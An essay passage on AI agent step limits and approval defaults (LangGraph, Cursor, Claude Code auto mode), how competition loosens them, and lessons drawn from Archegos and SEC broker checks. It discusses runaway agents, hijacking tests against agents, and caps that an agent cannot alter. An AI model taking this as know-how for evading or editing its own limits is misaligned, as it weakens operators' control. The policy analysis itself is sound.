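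LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, shows how a limit can stay the same while the products around it change. LangChain's *Graph API* listed a default limit of 25 steps in August 2025. In a simple agent, each round of a model call and the tool calls it requests takes two steps, so 25 steps allow about 12 rounds. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says that an agent usually reaches the limit because of an infinite loop, but that complex designs may reach it naturally. Its example of a higher setting was 100, while a later version, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, uses 1,000.

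By July 2026, LangChain's own coding agent rejected any limit below 25, the default maximum for another product. LangChain's reason was that a lower limit "would break otherwise-valid runs". The JavaScript version of Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for longer tasks, has a default of 10,000 steps, according to an AI-written answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?* that quotes the source code.

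Other toolkits also started with low limits. In 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK allowed 10 turns by default and CrewAI allowed 20 iterations. Among finished products, SourceCraft, a software development platform, sets no limit on its coding agent's automatic requests but advises users that 50 to 100 are enough for most tasks. TeamDay's *Smarter Agents, Better Navigation* (2026) says that the company's agents, which used to stop after a fixed number of steps, now run for as long as the task requires.

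| Product | Earlier default | Later default | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Pro plan | 10 tool calls, then 25 (by February 2025) | 200 (by June 2025) | Extra calls now use the customer's allowance |
| Visual Studio Code | 25 requests (August 2025) | 25 (August 2026) | No change |
| LangGraph | 25 steps (August 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | No change |
| TeamDay | A fixed number of steps | No fixed number (April 2026) | Agents can finish longer tasks |

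GitHub moved the other way in July 2026, when it introduced the session spending limits described earlier. It recommends them especially for automated work that nobody is watching, and they include the cost of any agents that the first agent starts. But the limits are optional, and GitHub calls them a soft cap.

### Longer tasks or tougher rivals

Better models would have pushed these limits up even without competition. In the coding sessions described earlier, a limit of 25 tool calls would have interrupted more than a tenth of instructions, while a limit of 200 would have interrupted fewer than a hundredth, so even a vendor with no rivals would have had good reason to make Cursor's change.

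The default of 10,000 steps is harder to explain this way. It allows about 5,000 rounds of model and tool calls, so at the typical pace on the general-purpose platform described earlier, a loop would run for eleven and a half hours before reaching the limit. A developer who wants protection from loops has to set a lower limit.

Visual Studio Code's limit was still 25 more than a year after Cursor raised its limit to 200. If vendors were racing each other rather than all responding to longer tasks, the others would soon have followed Cursor, whether or not their users' tasks had changed. Visual Studio Code's users could change the limit themselves, which probably eased the pressure to raise the default. In the forum threads, customers mention rivals when they ask for looser limits, but no vendor discussed here gave a rival's limit as its reason for raising its own.

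### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's auto mode removed a different kind of stop. The company introduced it in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic explained that Claude Code's cautious default settings prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

On August 14, five months after its debut as an optional preview, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and Anthropic stopped charging customers on these plans for the classifier's extra text. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

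Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the difference. Suppose developers who give agents long jobs produce 12.5 pull requests a month in either mode, and other developers produce 10. If only the first group turns auto mode on, auto mode users will produce 25% more pull requests even though the mode has no effect.

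Anthropic gives no method, period or starting level for the comparison. More pull requests could also mean smaller ones, or more work for reviewers. Enterprise customers kept the old default when Team customers switched, so Anthropic could run a better test by comparing how much each group's output changed after August 14. This would remove any difference that existed between the groups before.

Even if the gain is real, auto mode is an awkward example of competition weakening safety, since it caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. A vendor can improve protection by replacing an interruption with a better check, but raising a cap from 25 to 200 adds no such check.

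### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Banking offers a much better documented case of a firm loosening a limit for a customer. Credit Suisse sold swaps to Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune. The swaps paid Archegos the gains on shares it didn't own and charged it for the losses. To cover those losses, Archegos had to make a deposit, called margin, equal to a percentage of each position.

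A July 2021 report by the law firm Paul, Weiss for Credit Suisse's board found that in 2019 the bank had agreed to Archegos's request to cut its swap margins from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. A deposit of $100 million could then support $1.33 billion of positions instead of $500 million, and a 7.5% fall in price would use up the deposit.

In 2020 Archegos exceeded Credit Suisse's limit on potential exposure more than tenfold. Early in 2021 the bank proposed stricter margins, but Archegos put off discussing them and the bank didn't insist. Archegos collapsed that March, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in about $16 million of revenue the year before.

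Archegos dealt with several banks, so Credit Suisse risked losing the client if it refused. But some of those banks lost little or nothing, which suggests that competition didn't force anyone into Credit Suisse's position. Paul, Weiss mostly blamed managers and risk staff who saw the warnings and failed to act.

The incentives could be worse with AI agents, because a vendor that raises an agent's cap mostly risks its customers' money and records. Credit Suisse gave way even though it was risking its own money.

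### Buyers, liability and insurance

Large buyers already slow some of this loosening. Anthropic delayed the new default for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it, and those administrators can switch auto mode off for the whole organization. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar controls that let an organization block the levels that skip approval. But Microsoft doesn't mark the limit of 25 requests as a setting that organizations can manage, so a company that wants everyone to keep that limit may have to rely on its employees not to change it.

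Buyers can reward a safer product only if they can tell it is safer. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it advertised a test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents succeeded, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's Codex with automatic review. Anthropic had commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Still, vendors will evidently compete on safety when they have a number to advertise. A comparable number for action caps would be how many bad actions an agent takes before something stops it.

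A company has more reason to keep a cap tight when it pays for runaway usage. AWS gave up about 70% of the charge when it cut the bill of the operator who had scanned DN42. A provider that often does this will want to stop such runs early. Cursor's new pricing weakened that incentive by moving the cost of extra calls to the customer.

When an agent harms outsiders, the business that runs it is usually the first to be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and ordered it to compensate the passenger. A business that is a big enough customer to influence its vendor can demand that the vendor tighten the caps or share the losses.

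Insurers could estimate how often agents run away more accurately than a single company can. An insurer covering 1,000 companies like the one in the earlier example, with a runaway every 20 months on average, would see about 600 runaways in a year and could estimate the monthly rate per company at between roughly 0.046 and 0.054. It could then charge lower premiums to customers with lower caps. This assumes that runaways happen independently. A faulty update to a popular model could set off hundreds of them on the same day, and an insurer might exclude such events from its policies.

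### A common floor

A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of being careless. Until 2011, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. Checks take time, and the fastest traders wanted to avoid even tiny delays, so a broker could win business by skipping the checks.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, ended this. Every broker with access to an exchange must now check orders against preset credit or capital limits before sending them, and must block orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

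The rule lets brokers choose their own limits, so they can still compete by setting loose ones. The limits that failed at Merrill Lynch and Knight were in place after the rule took effect. The SEC could punish the two firms afterward, but requiring them to set limits had not ensured that those limits were useful.

A common minimum standard for agents would face the same difficulty, because no single number suits both an agent that answers email and one that updates 400 records. The standard could still require every unattended agent to have a latching cap that the agent can't change. The operator would choose the number but would have to show that it keeps a runaway agent's damage below a stated loss and would have stopped past accidents, a test that Merrill Lynch's limit would have failed.

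Some limits vary less from job to job. In *O3*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user argued that the company should limit unsuccessful or identical consecutive calls instead of all calls. A floor could set a default for these limits, with exceptions for harmless loops. It could also require vendors to publish how often their caps trip and how much damage runaways do before a cap stops them. Buyers could then compare products on more than a month's trial, but vendors would need a shared definition of a runaway, since otherwise each would choose one that made its product look good.

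Enforcement would be harder than in trading, where every order has to pass through a broker. Anyone can download LangGraph and set the limit to a million. For some actions, the service that receives them can enforce a limit, as a broker does. Amazon's email service limits every new customer, whichever agent sends the messages. It has an incentive to do so because other providers may block mail from a service that carries spam. But the record agent writes to its own company's database, so no outside service would limit how many customer records it could change in a loop.
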